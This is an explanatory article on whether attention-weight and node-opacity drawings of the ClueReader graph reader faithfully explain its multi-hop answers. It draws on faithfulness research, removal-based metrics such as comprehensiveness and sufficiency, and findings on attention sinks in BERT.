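# Attention Weights and Node Opacity as Explanations of a Neural Reader's Answers

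## Graph-based readers and the pictures drawn from them

In natural language processing, a reader is a model that answers a question from documents or facts supplied with the question. Some readers turn the documents into a graph, a network of nodes joined by edges, where a node may stand for a place, a person, a whole document or a possible answer. The model passes information along the edges for several rounds, scores some of the nodes and picks an answer from the scores. Researchers who build such readers sometimes publish drawings of the graph, in which thick lines mark the connections with the most weight and dark nodes mark the highest scores. They present these drawings as a view of the model's reasoning.

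Gao, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network for Multi-hop Machine Reading Comprehension*, drew pictures of this kind for a reader called ClueReader. A revised account appeared in a journal as *ClueReader* (2023). One of the figures shows six graphs, each from a question the model answered correctly, with nodes in five colours. According to the caption, thicker edges have higher attention weights, and darker green or blue nodes have higher output values than paler nodes of the same type. A viewer who follows the thick lines to the darkest node will probably think that path explains the answer.

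The thickness of a line and the shade of a node each represent a number from inside the model's calculation. Thick lines and dark nodes might show why the model answered as it did, but what a viewer can conclude from them depends on where in the calculation those numbers arise.

### Questions that need more than one document

ClueReader answers multi-hop questions, which are meant to require combining facts from more than one document. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the question is which administrative territory contains the Hampton Wick War Memorial, and it comes with a set of documents and a list of candidate answers. One document connects the memorial with Hampton Wick. Another mentions both Hampton Wick and the London Borough of Richmond upon Thames, which is the correct answer. A person can connect the memorial to the borough through Hampton Wick.

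Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call such a sequence a reasoning chain if each intermediate conclusion is a necessary premise for the next. Each step is a hop. A model that could have reached the borough without Hampton Wick has therefore not reasoned in several steps, whatever the documents contain. Mavi and colleagues also report that many researchers doubt whether accurate models reason this way. Experiments have traced a significant part of the accuracy on multi-hop tests to pattern matching and single-step shortcuts.

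The memorial question comes from WikiHop, a collection that Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017) built automatically and described in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*. They started from Wikidata, a database of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object, and made a query by blanking out the object. From the Wikipedia article about the subject, they followed links through chains of at most three articles until they reached things of the right type to be the answer (countries, say, if the relation was "country"). These became the candidates, and the opening paragraphs of the articles along the way became the documents, which therefore include chains that lead to wrong answers as well as a chain that leads to the right one. They dropped any question whose answer already appeared in the subject's own article. WikiHop has 51,318 questions,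 with about 14 documents and 20 candidates each on average in the training portion.

Welbl and colleagues applied the same method to medicine and called the result MedHop. Each of its 2,508 queries gives a drug and a list of candidates, and the task is to pick the candidate that interacts with that drug. The documents are abstracts of research papers. In their example, one abstract links the drug leuprolide to a protein and another links that protein to triptorelin, which is the answer. A typical query has nine candidates, and the average number of abstracts per query is 36. The data identify drugs by accession numbers such as DB00007 instead of names.

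It is hard to write questions like these that can't be answered without following the chain. In a first version of WikiHop, Welbl and colleagues found that the presence of certain documents predicted the answer. If the article on London was included, for example, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom, whatever the question. A rule that used only such co-occurrences, with no understanding of the text, scored 74.6%. They filtered the data heavily, which lowered the rule's score to 36.7%, still well above the 11.5% expected from random guessing.

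They also asked crowd workers to check questions from the development set, which researchers hold back from training and use for testing. Among the facts that the workers judged to follow, or likely to follow, from the documents, 44.1% needed only one document. ClueReader's drawings come from this same development set, and their captions do not identify the queries, so some of the drawn graphs may belong to questions that a person could answer in one hop.

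On questions where all annotators agreed that the fact follows from the documents, Gao and colleagues found that ClueReader scored 74.9% when several documents were needed and 74.0% when one was enough. They take the higher figure as proof that the model works on purely multi-hop questions. The result does show that the model has no special trouble with such questions, but it doesn't show how the model gets them right, because a model that relied on shortcuts throughout could also score about equally on both kinds.

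### From documents to a graph

The reasoning graph is the graph of entities, documents and candidate answers over which a graph-based reader computes. ClueReader's has five types of node:

| Type of node | What it stands for | Example from the memorial question | Colour in the drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An occurrence of the thing the query is about | "Hampton Wick War Memorial" | Grey |
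| Reasoning | A name or noun phrase that may link subject and answer | "Hampton Wick" | Orange |
| Mention | One occurrence of a candidate answer in a document | "London Borough of Richmond upon Thames", at one place in the text | Green |
| Support | A whole document | The document that names both Hampton Wick and the borough | Red |
| Candidate | One possible answer, however often it occurs | The borough, as an option on the list | Blue |

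Ordinary software picks out these nodes before the neural network processes them. Text matching finds the subjects and the mentions, and a language toolkit called spaCy finds the names and noun phrases that become reasoning nodes. The toolkit can miss some, and Gao and colleagues suspect that it did on MedHop. The graph, and any drawing of it, would then lack the entities that connect one document to the next.

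Fixed rules then add edges of ten types. A subject node connects to each reasoning node in the same document. Two reasoning nodes connect if they come from the same document or name the same entity. A reasoning node connects to each mention node in its document, and a mention node connects to its candidate. For the memorial question, these rules allow a path from the memorial to "Hampton Wick" in one document, then to "Hampton Wick" in the other document, then to the mention of the borough beside it, and finally to the borough as a candidate. Gao and colleagues present this path as their model's procedure. So far, though, it is only a path that the rules allow. A person can find it in the documents without running the model, and Gao and colleagues give no attention weights for its edges.

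The tenth rule in the 2021 account joins any two nodes that the other nine have left apart, so every node is a neighbour of every other. A graph of 100 nodes then has 4,950 edges, including a direct edge from the memorial to the borough. Gao and colleagues left this type of edge out of their schematic diagram for clarity, but they do not say whether the drawings of real questions include it.

The drawings combine information from two sources, which a viewer should keep apart. String matching and hand-written rules determine the layout of nodes and edges, which would look the same if the network had learned nothing. Only the thickness of the lines and the darkness of the nodes come from the trained model.

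### Message passing and attention

ClueReader first turns the text behind each node into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and mixes in information from the query. The graph part of the model then repeatedly updates each node's vector from the vectors of its neighbours, a process called message passing. Each round of updates is a layer. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension across Multiple Documents by Reasoning over Heterogeneous Graphs* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the two steps of a layer in HDE, the earlier reader on which much of ClueReader's design is based. The model first aggregates the vectors of a node's neighbours into one, then combines it with the node's own vector.

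For the memorial question, this means that the vector of the first "Hampton Wick" node can contain something derived from the memorial after one layer. Such information can reach the "Hampton Wick" node in the other document after two layers, the mention of the borough after three, and the borough as a candidate after four. ClueReader performed best with five layers. Gao and colleagues call the number of layers the number of hops, which is common usage, but a layer is a round of arithmetic in which all nodes change at once, while Mavi and colleagues use "hop" to mean a step of inference. The two numbers need not match, because the tenth type of edge lets information from the memorial reach the borough in a single layer, without passing through Hampton Wick.

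HDE gives equal weight to all neighbours that share a type of edge with the node. ClueReader gives them unequal weights, by a method from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*. Take a node *i* with vector $h_i$ and a neighbour *j* with vector $h_j$. The model multiplies both vectors by a matrix $W$, whose entries it has learned in training, and a small learned function $a$ turns the pair into a single raw score, $e_{ij} = a(Wh_i, Wh_j)$. It does this for every neighbour of *i* and converts the raw scores into shares:

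$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N_i} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of *i*'s neighbours, in which Veličković and colleagues include *i* itself. The share $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The new vector of node *i* is then a weighted sum of its neighbours' transformed vectors, put through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h_i' = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N_i} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\right)$$

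Suppose a node has three neighbours with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so one neighbour's weight can rise only if others fall. They are also directional, so *j*'s weight in *i*'s sum usually differs from *i*'s weight in *j*'s, because each node's weights are normalised over its own neighbours. Training fixes $W$ and $a$, but the model computes new attention weights for every question.

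In practice, a layer contains several attention heads. Each head is an independent copy of this calculation with its own matrix and weights, and the layer joins or averages their results. ClueReader also keeps separate weights for each type of edge, and divides the messages of each type by the number of neighbours of that type. After each layer, it applies learned gates that control how much of the new vector replaces the old one. Without gates or something similar, the nodes' vectors tend to become alike as layers are added.

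Veličković and colleagues tested how much unequal weights contribute, using a protein task in which the model had to label the nodes of graphs not used in training. Their network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.973. The same network with equal weights reached 0.934, and a simpler network that ignored the graph reached 0.422. Unequal weights helped, but most of the improvement over the simpler network was achieved without them. If the equal-weight network were drawn by ClueReader's rules, all of a node's incoming lines would have the same thickness. The result may not carry over to question answering, though Tu and colleagues preferred equal weights for HDE after comparing the alternatives on their own validation data.

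After the last layer, ClueReader converts vectors into the output scores it uses to choose the answer. One small network scores each candidate node, another scores each mention node, and a formula combines these scores into a final score for each possible answer. Subject, reasoning and support nodes receive no output score.

ClueReader's design draws on the neuroscience idea of a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that responds only to one familiar person or thing, with a much larger network behind it producing that response. The candidate nodes act as these cells and the rest of the graph as the network.

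### How well ClueReader answers

ClueReader answered 72.0% of the questions in the WikiHop test set correctly, against 70.9% for HDE. In a test by Welbl and colleagues, a person got 74% of 100 development-set questions right, and the figure rose to 85% on questions that annotators had first checked. ClueReader therefore performed respectably for its time. Its small gain over HDE is weak evidence about attention in particular, because ClueReader also added new kinds of node.

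On MedHop, however, ClueReader scored 46.0%, slightly below the 47.8% of BiDAF, an older model that reads the documents as one long text and uses no graph. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the missing reasoning nodes. Their results table takes four baselines from Welbl and colleagues, including BiDAF, but omits the strongest, which scored 58.4%. That baseline ignores the documents and picks the candidate that was most often the right answer in the training data. The MedHop drawings could still be accurate, but they are an odd place to look for insight into how drugs interact, because the model they depict did worse than a rule that ignores the evidence.

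Graph-based readers already had competitors that needed no graph. Gao and colleagues discuss Longformer, which accepts texts of up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), where its predecessors stopped at 512, and takes the question, the candidates and all the documents as one continuous text. More recent work has used WikiHop to study large language models. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) does this, but leaves out MedHop because its topics are few and its answers are scientific acronyms or protein labels. Large language models also compute attention weights, but between pieces of text, so they have no candidate nodes or mention nodes to shade unless someone builds a graph for them.

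### What the drawings are supposed to show

Gao and colleagues drew their pictures with NetworkX, a software package for graphs. They made two figures of six graphs each, one for WikiHop and one for MedHop. In both figures, a node's colour shows its type and an edge's thickness shows its attention weight. The opacity of candidate and mention nodes shows their output scores relative to other nodes of the same type. These scores differ so much that some of the nodes are almost transparent.

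They sensibly chose to show both quantities. They point out that the weighted edges alone do not determine the answer, because the output layer still has to turn the final vectors into scores. A picture of only the edges would leave out this last step.

Gao and colleagues make strong claims for the result. They interpret thicker edges as those that training has made more important. They describe the reading processes of earlier graph-based models as "still inexplicable" and count the display of ClueReader's internal state among their main contributions. In the journal version, they write that the weighted graph "provides the evidence during reading". This could mean only that the graph holds the material from which the model computes, which is true by construction. It could also mean that the heavy edges and dark nodes are the evidence on which a particular answer rested. That is a causal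 claim, and testing it requires changing those edges or nodes and checking whether the answer changes. They tested disconnecting whole types of node, but not the particular edges and nodes that stand out in a drawing.

They infer from the pictures that the model had not learned to tell the drugs in MedHop apart, because the nodes in the MedHop graphs differ less in opacity than those in the WikiHop graphs. The low accuracy on MedHop fits this. The inference only compares two sets of scores, so it does not depend on treating a thick line as a reason for the model's answer.

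To examine single questions, they also generated web pages that mark the highest-scoring nodes in the text of the documents. One page shows a query about which territory Queensville is in, where the answer is the regional municipality of York. They wanted to see whether the marked passages make sense to a person who has read the documents and knows the answer. A passage can pass that check because it contains the right words, even if the model scored it on some other basis.

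Gao and colleagues do not say which layer's or head's weights the lines represent, or whether they added or averaged several. They also do not say how they handled direction, although the edges are undirected and each pair of nodes has a weight in each direction. With five layers and two directions, there are at least ten weights for each line, which has only one thickness. An edge could have a large weight in the first layer and a negligible one in the last. Different choices could therefore produce different pictures of the same answer, and a viewer cannot tell which one is shown.

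Veličković and colleagues are more careful with a similar figure of their own, in which the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. They state that the thickness of an edge combines the weights of all eight heads in both directions. They leave interpreting the weights to future work because, they say, doing it properly would require more knowledge of the subject matter.

A further gap is that all twelve of ClueReader's graphs come from questions the model answered correctly. Gao and colleagues report that it answered 3,410 questions correctly and 1,719 wrongly in the WikiHop development set, and 165 correctly and 177 wrongly in MedHop. They do not explain how they chose the six examples from each dataset. Graphs of the errors would have been more informative. If they show equally neat paths of thick lines ending in an equally dark but wrong candidate, then a neat path is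 no sign of sound reasoning. If instead the lines lead to the right answer while the model picks another, then the lines do not reliably indicate which answer the model chooses.

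## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model answers "United Kingdom" to a question about a French village because one of the documents is an article on London. A drawing with its thickest lines around the London article would be faithful because it shows the model's real reason, even though that reason is a bad one.

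People tend to judge an explanation by whether they would have given the same reasons, which tests plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell that an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also advise against scoring explanations by their agreement with human-supplied correct labels, because these reflect how the model ought to behave, and an explanation method must also work when the model is wrong. By this standard, *ClueReader* tests only plausibility when it checks whether the highest-scoring passages make sense to a person who has read the documents.

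Some designers say that their models don't need to be tested for faithfulness because the explanation is part of how the model computes its answer. *ClueReader* makes roughly this argument, saying that attention selects which nodes influence which. Jacovi and Goldberg treat any claim of built-in interpretability as unproven until someone has tested it, and they cite attention as a case where later work cast doubt on the claim.

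### Convincing but wrong, and right but unconvincing

A system that gives plausible but unfaithful explanations is easy to build. One of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations to justify each prediction. Its justifications will resemble the reasons people give, but nothing guarantees that they match what the predicting model did.

Their other example is an imaginary system that produces heat maps, colouring each word by its supposed importance. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, although every map misreports what influenced the model. Usefulness is therefore distinct from both faithfulness and plausibility, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language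 Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists it beside them as "utility". Unfaithful explanations are most dangerous where people act on the stated reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual grounds. In such cases, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be worse than any other kind.

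The opposite mismatch occurs in real models. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied a reader that finds the answer to a question in a short passage. In one example, the passage says where two American football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Without the word "Broncos", a person cannot tell which team the question is about. The model still gave the right answer without it, and its confidence hardly changed (from 0.90 to 0.92 for the start of the answer, and from 0.89 to 0.88 for the end). A heat map that scores each word by the effect of deleting it would therefore leave "Broncos" unmarked. The map would be correct, although most people would think it was broken. Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the model.

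They then kept deleting the least important words for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across the dataset, the questions shrank to about 2.3 words on average. Crowd workers who saw the shortened questions scored 31.7 out of 100, against 80.6 for those who saw the full ones. A picture of a reader's graph may therefore look odd and still be accurate, because the reader itself may work in an odd way.

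### Attention that people preferred

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured both the plausibility and the faithfulness of the same attention weights. The task was to decide what attitude one party in a sentence has towards another party or thing. In "I respect my collaborator", the attitude is positive and the word "respect" shows it. In MPQA, one of their datasets, annotators had marked the words that express each attitude.

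They trained two versions of a network that assigns attention weights to words. One version learned its weights from the correct labels alone. For the other, they added a penalty when the weights departed from the words that annotators had marked, and they called the result trained attention. Trained attention improved the network's accuracy on MPQA from 62.4% to 68.7% when the only choices were positive, negative and neutral.

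Zhong and colleagues then showed crowd workers both sets of weights for sentences that both versions had classified correctly. In about 700 judgements, workers preferred trained attention 34.7% of the time and ordinary attention 18.0% of the time, with the rest draws. Training made attention more plausible to the workers, who found the ordinary weights sensible in 87.9% of cases and the trained weights in 93.3%.

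To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn and identified the most influential word as the one whose masking most reduced the model's confidence in its prediction. They then went through the words from highest to lowest attention weight, adding up the weights until they reached that word. The total would be close to zero if the weights were a good guide to influence, and about 0.5 if the order were unrelated to it. For trained attention on MPQA, the total was 0.688, and the search took about 17 words on average. The trained weights, which people preferred, were therefore a worse guide to the most influential word than a random order would have been.

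The same kind of training worked well on another dataset, GFBF, whose sentences describe one thing helping or harming another. For correct predictions on GFBF, the number of words to search fell from 8.5 to 2.0 and the weight passed fell from 0.78 to 0.10. Zhong and colleagues suspect the annotations explain the difference from MPQA. GFBF's annotators marked fewer than two words per sentence on average, while MPQA's marked more than four, including words the model may not have needed, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". Plausibility and faithfulness can therefore improve together, but higher plausibility is not evidence that faithfulness has improved.

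The faithfulness test considers only one word per sentence, and masking that word understates its influence if another word provides the same information. Even so, a display that emphasizes other words over the one with the largest measured effect is a poor account of what the model used.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A removal test need not stop at one word. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures for an explanation that marks some part of the input as the evidence for a prediction. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes both as widely adopted. Let $x$ be the whole input, $r$ the marked evidence, and $m(x)_j$ the probability that the model gives to its original answer $j$. Then

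$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input with the marked evidence removed. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the answer's probability when the evidence goes, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only the evidence stays. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means that the evidence was nearly enough by itself.

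Suppose a reader gives the London Borough of Richmond upon Thames a probability of 0.80 as the territory that contains the Hampton Wick War Memorial, and an explanation marks two sentences. Removing them lowers the probability to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Keeping only those two sentences gives 0.75, so sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. Both values support the explanation. The other rows below, also with invented numbers, show why one measure is not enough.

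| What the explanation marks | Probability after removing it | Probability after keeping only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences that the model needs | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| One of the two sentences that it needs | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| One of two sentences that state the same fact | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| A sentence that makes no difference | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

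Explanations that include only one of two needed sentences matter most for multi-hop questions. Removing either sentence does as much damage as removing both, so comprehensiveness alone cannot detect that the explanation left one out. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that treating any heat map as faithful means assuming that the parts of the input contribute independently. A reader that combined facts from two documents would violate that assumption on exactly the questions that graph-based readers are supposed to handle.

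Either measure can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the words marked as evidence, which counts against the explanation. Negative sufficiency means it became more confident when it saw only the evidence. If an explanation marked only "did" in the question about Tesla and left the passage intact, its sufficiency would be 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. This is an excellent score, even though the explanation is absurd. The measure would still be working properly, because "did" really was enough for that model.

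Attention weights and similar scores are graded, so someone has to choose a cut-off for what counts as evidence. DeYoung and colleagues tried several, removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words by score and averaging the results. The viewer of a drawing likewise has to decide how thick a line must be to count as part of the explanation.

DeYoung and colleagues offered these measures as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. Researchers are still studying it. Sun's thesis, for example, includes a framework for testing whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable for the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out. One objection to removal tests is that a text with parts removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

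### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg infer that every method will misrepresent the model on some inputs, so a critic can always find a counterexample. They consider it unproductive to keep refuting methods this way, and would prefer researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given group of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

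DeYoung and colleagues' results fit that suggestion. On film reviews, removing the words with the highest attention weights lowered the probability of the model's prediction by 0.129 on average, compared with 0.058 when words were removed in random order. On MultiRC, a set of questions whose answers depend on several sentences, the falls were 0.036 and 0.029. Attention therefore partly identified the words that mattered in the reviews, but barely did so on MultiRC, the task closer to multi-hop reading. Removing the words ranked highest by LIME, a method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, lowered the probability by 0.213 on MultiRC. LIME has an advantage on this test because it also works by altering the input, but that does not explain why attention barely beat a random order. On the same questions, attention agreed better than LIME with the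 evidence that human annotators had marked.

These numbers are informative only in comparison with the random order. A fall of 0.036 is little evidence of faithfulness, because arbitrary words produce nearly as much. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open how to define degrees of faithfulness formally, and without a reference point of this kind no result could refute the claim that an explanation is "partly faithful".

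For graph networks, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, define a graded measure. They treat an explanation as a function $p$ that predicts how the model's output $F$ will change when the graph $G$ changes slightly to $G'$. Unfaithfulness is the average squared gap between the predicted change and the real one:

$$\Delta(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\big(p(G) - p(G')\big) - \big(F(G) - F(G')\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

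The changes may affect node features or edge strengths. An explanation with a value of zero would predict the effect of every such change exactly. Nobody can calculate this value from one of ClueReader's drawings alone, because a thick line doesn't show how far the answer's score would fall if the edge were weaker, and the viewer has to predict that.

### The argument from the picture to the explanation

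Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, observe that people who present attention weights as insight into a model usually assume, without saying so, that the heavily weighted inputs are responsible for the output. For a drawing of a reasoning graph, that assumption breaks down into five premises:

1. The number in the drawing is one that the model computed.
2. A large weight means a large effect on the receiving node.
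3. A large effect on a node means a large effect on the answer.
4. The model decides the answer in the graph.
5. A node's vector carries what its label says.

If all five premises hold, a viewer may conclude that the thick lines and dark nodes show why the model gave its answer. If one fails, the drawing could still match the model's reasons by chance, but the viewer would have no grounds for thinking so. Each premise can hold for some questions and fail for others, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view of faithfulness.

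Similar drawings can show quite different numbers. Wang and colleagues also draw graphs with varying node opacity and edge thickness, but theirs show influence scores, which estimate how much each node or edge raises (blue) or lowers (red) the model's output. A thick edge in their graphs represents an estimated effect, though the estimate may be bad, whereas in ClueReader's graphs it represents only an attention weight, from which the viewer has to infer the effect. For the premise to hold, the thickness must correspond to a weight that the model used on this question. If the thickness combines weights from several heads or layers, the combination must preserve the pattern that mattered. Opacity, as a relative score, needs a similar check.

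A viewer who treats attention weights as a measure of influence on the receiving node assumes that removing a neighbour with a large weight would change the node's vector more than removing one with a small weight. But the model multiplies each weight by the neighbour's transformed vector, so the neighbour's contribution depends on both. The assumption therefore holds only if differences in the size of those vectors don't cancel out the differences in weight, and if the heavily weighted neighbours supply something that the others do not.

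A change in one node's vector affects the answer only if it survives the remaining layers and gates and then changes the candidates' scores unequally. If it raised every score by the same amount, the answer would stay the same. For a path of thick lines to be a faithful explanation, each node on the path must also pass on what it received from the one before. The memorial might strongly affect the "Hampton Wick" node, and "Hampton Wick" might strongly affect the borough, but the part of the vector that reached the borough might not depend on the memorial. The path would then look unbroken in the drawing, even though the model had not connected the memorial to the borough through it.

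ClueReader's text encoder reads the documents and combines them with the query before any messages pass along the graph's edges. If the candidates' vectors already differ enough at that stage to determine the answer, message passing can still produce large and uneven attention weights without changing it. The weights can explain the answer only if the answer depends on what passes along the edges, in which case disabling or scrambling message passing should change many of the model's answers.

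A node's label is the text from which the model built its starting vector, but the vector can also contain information from other text. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) describes this problem in text classifiers whose encoder reads the whole input in both directions. Each word's vector then also reflects the surrounding text, so an attention weight applies to the word in its context. Tutek and Šnajder add that training a network only to classify texts does not require it to preserve each word's identity, and they suspect that this weakens the link between a word and its vector. ClueReader's encoder also reads in both directions, and its graph layers mix the vectors further. By the last layer, the node labelled "Hampton Wick" may hold information from many other nodes. The label is a fair description only if the node's effect on the answer comes mainly from information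 about Hampton Wick.

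## What an attention weight measures and what it leaves out

A thick line in one of ClueReader's drawings means one neighbour received a large share of a node's weighted sum. That share is one of several numbers that determine the neighbour's effect on the node, and the model takes many more steps to get from the node to the answer.

### From one weight to the answer

Consider the mention of the London Borough of Richmond upon Thames in the memorial question, and the "Hampton Wick" node from the same document. Let $n_i$ be the mention's vector and $n_j$ the vector of "Hampton Wick". In *ClueReader*, the raw score for this pair is

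$$e_{ij} = \text{MLP}(W_n n_i \,\Vert\, W_n n_j)$$

where $\Vert$ joins two vectors end to end and MLP is a small neural network. The model computes such a score for every neighbour and converts the scores into shares with the same softmax formula as Veličković and colleagues. The shares then enter the update of the mention's vector in layer $l$:

$$n_i^{l+1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\Big\Vert_{k=1}^{K}\, \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N_i}\sum_{r \in R_{ij}} \frac{1}{|N_i^r|}\,\alpha_{rij}^{k,l}\, W_{rij}^{k,l}\, n_j^l\right)$$

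In the formula, the model multiplies the vector of "Hampton Wick" by a matrix $W$ that depends on the edge type $r$ to produce the message. It multiplies the message by the attention weight and divides it by $|N_i^r|$, the number of neighbours that the mention has through edges of that type. It then adds up the results for all neighbours and applies $\sigma$, once for each of the $K$ attention heads.

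The division alone can reverse which of two lines should be thicker. Suppose the mention's attention weight is 0.5 for "Hampton Wick", one of ten reasoning nodes in the document, and 0.2 for its only candidate node. After the division, the coefficients are 0.05 and 0.2. If thickness shows the attention weight, the thicker line belongs to the message with the smaller coefficient.

The new vector next passes through two gates. The first blends it with a summary $q_i$ of the question, and the second blends the result with the vector as it was before the first gate:

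$$\tilde{n}_i = \beta_i \odot \tanh(q_i) + (1-\beta_i) \odot n_i$$

$$n_i' = x_i \odot \tanh(\tilde{n}_i) + (1-x_i) \odot n_i$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The model computes the gates $\beta_i$ and $x_i$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, from the node's vector and the question. Where $\beta_i$ is 0.8, the first gate keeps only a fifth of what attention put into the vector, although the second can restore part of the rest.

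In the next layer, the model uses the mention's updated vector to compute messages to its neighbours, with new attention weights. ClueReader uses the same learned parameters in all five layers, but the attention weights change because the vectors do. The effect of a first-layer attention weight therefore goes through four more rounds of transforming, scaling and gating before it reaches the output scores, and the drawing shows none of these rounds.

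### How the thinnest line can matter most

Even without the gates and the later layers, a viewer can tell little about a message's effect from its weight unless they know what the weight multiplies. Suppose a node has three neighbours, A, B and C, and, for simplicity, a candidate's score is the weighted sum of the effects each message would have on it at full weight.

| Neighbour | Attention weight | Effect of its message at full weight | Contribution to the score | Score if the neighbour were absent |
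|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.06 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.1 | +3.0 | +0.30 | 0.00 |

The score is 0.06 − 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.30. The contributions of A and B cancel out, so the whole score comes from C, which has the thinnest line. B's line is three times as thick as C's, but B counts against the candidate. Attention weights are never negative, so a drawing that uses one line colour for all of them can't show that B lowers the score.

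The last column shows that A's presence lowers the score, even though its own contribution is slightly positive. Without A, the softmax would divide A's share between B and C, raising their weights to 0.75 and 0.25. The score would then be 0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 3.0 = 0.60, twice what it was. A lowers the score because it takes up weight that C would otherwise receive. Someone who saw A's thick line as support for the answer would be wrong about the direction of its effect.

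Real networks are more complicated than this, and contributions no longer simply add once a nonlinear function comes between the sum and the score. That makes the weights harder to interpret and gives no reason to expect them to match the effects more closely.

### Large weights on short messages

The example uses invented numbers, and in a trained model the messages might be so similar in size that the weights would be a good enough guide. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, examined this in BERT, a language model that computes attention between the words of a text. BERT's attention also multiplies each transformed vector, $f(x_j)$, by a weight before summing them. They proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ alone, because a transformed vector with a length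 close to zero adds almost nothing to the sum, whatever its weight.

They ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through BERT's 144 attention heads. Within a head, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths averaged 22% of the mean. Variation of that size would change some positions in a ranking by weight but preserve its overall order. Some heads varied much more, and in the most variable one the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

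The serious discrepancy concerned a few tokens. BERT's input contains a separator marker after each passage, and this marker receives very large attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that its transformed vectors were short, and that they tended to be shortest where the weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). The two factors therefore largely cancelled, and little information came from the marker. For ordinary words, the correlation between weight and length was only −0.06, so the two did not systematically cancel.

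An earlier analysis by Clark and colleagues had suggested a reason for the large weights. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is useful to that head. The separator is present in every input, so the weight can go there with little effect. Clark and colleagues called this a no-op, a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing, and found that changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions. This is possible because the separator's vectors are short, as Kobayashi and colleagues found. Researchers now call positions that collect large weights in this way "attention sinks", and in large language models the first token of a text is often one.

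Nobody has reported a search for sinks in ClueReader, but its equations allow them. ClueReader computes the raw score and the message with different matrices, so training can give a neighbour a high score and a negligible message. In a drawing, a sink would be a node with thick lines from many directions, and most viewers would interpret it as central to the reasoning.

BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, which the attention weights don't show. When Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent, the ranks had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Someone looking only at the weights would think that BERT treats "the" much like any other word.

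Vector length is a better measure than weight, but it still leaves out direction. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector can change a node in a way the final scorer ignores. In the example above, the messages from A and C could have the same length.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) identified a separate problem: quite different weights can produce the same result. Suppose a head's messages are single numbers, and three neighbours send 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a sum of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A drawing of the first set would emphasize the middle neighbour and a drawing of the second would emphasize the outer two, but the receiving node would be identical, and so would everything the model computed from it.

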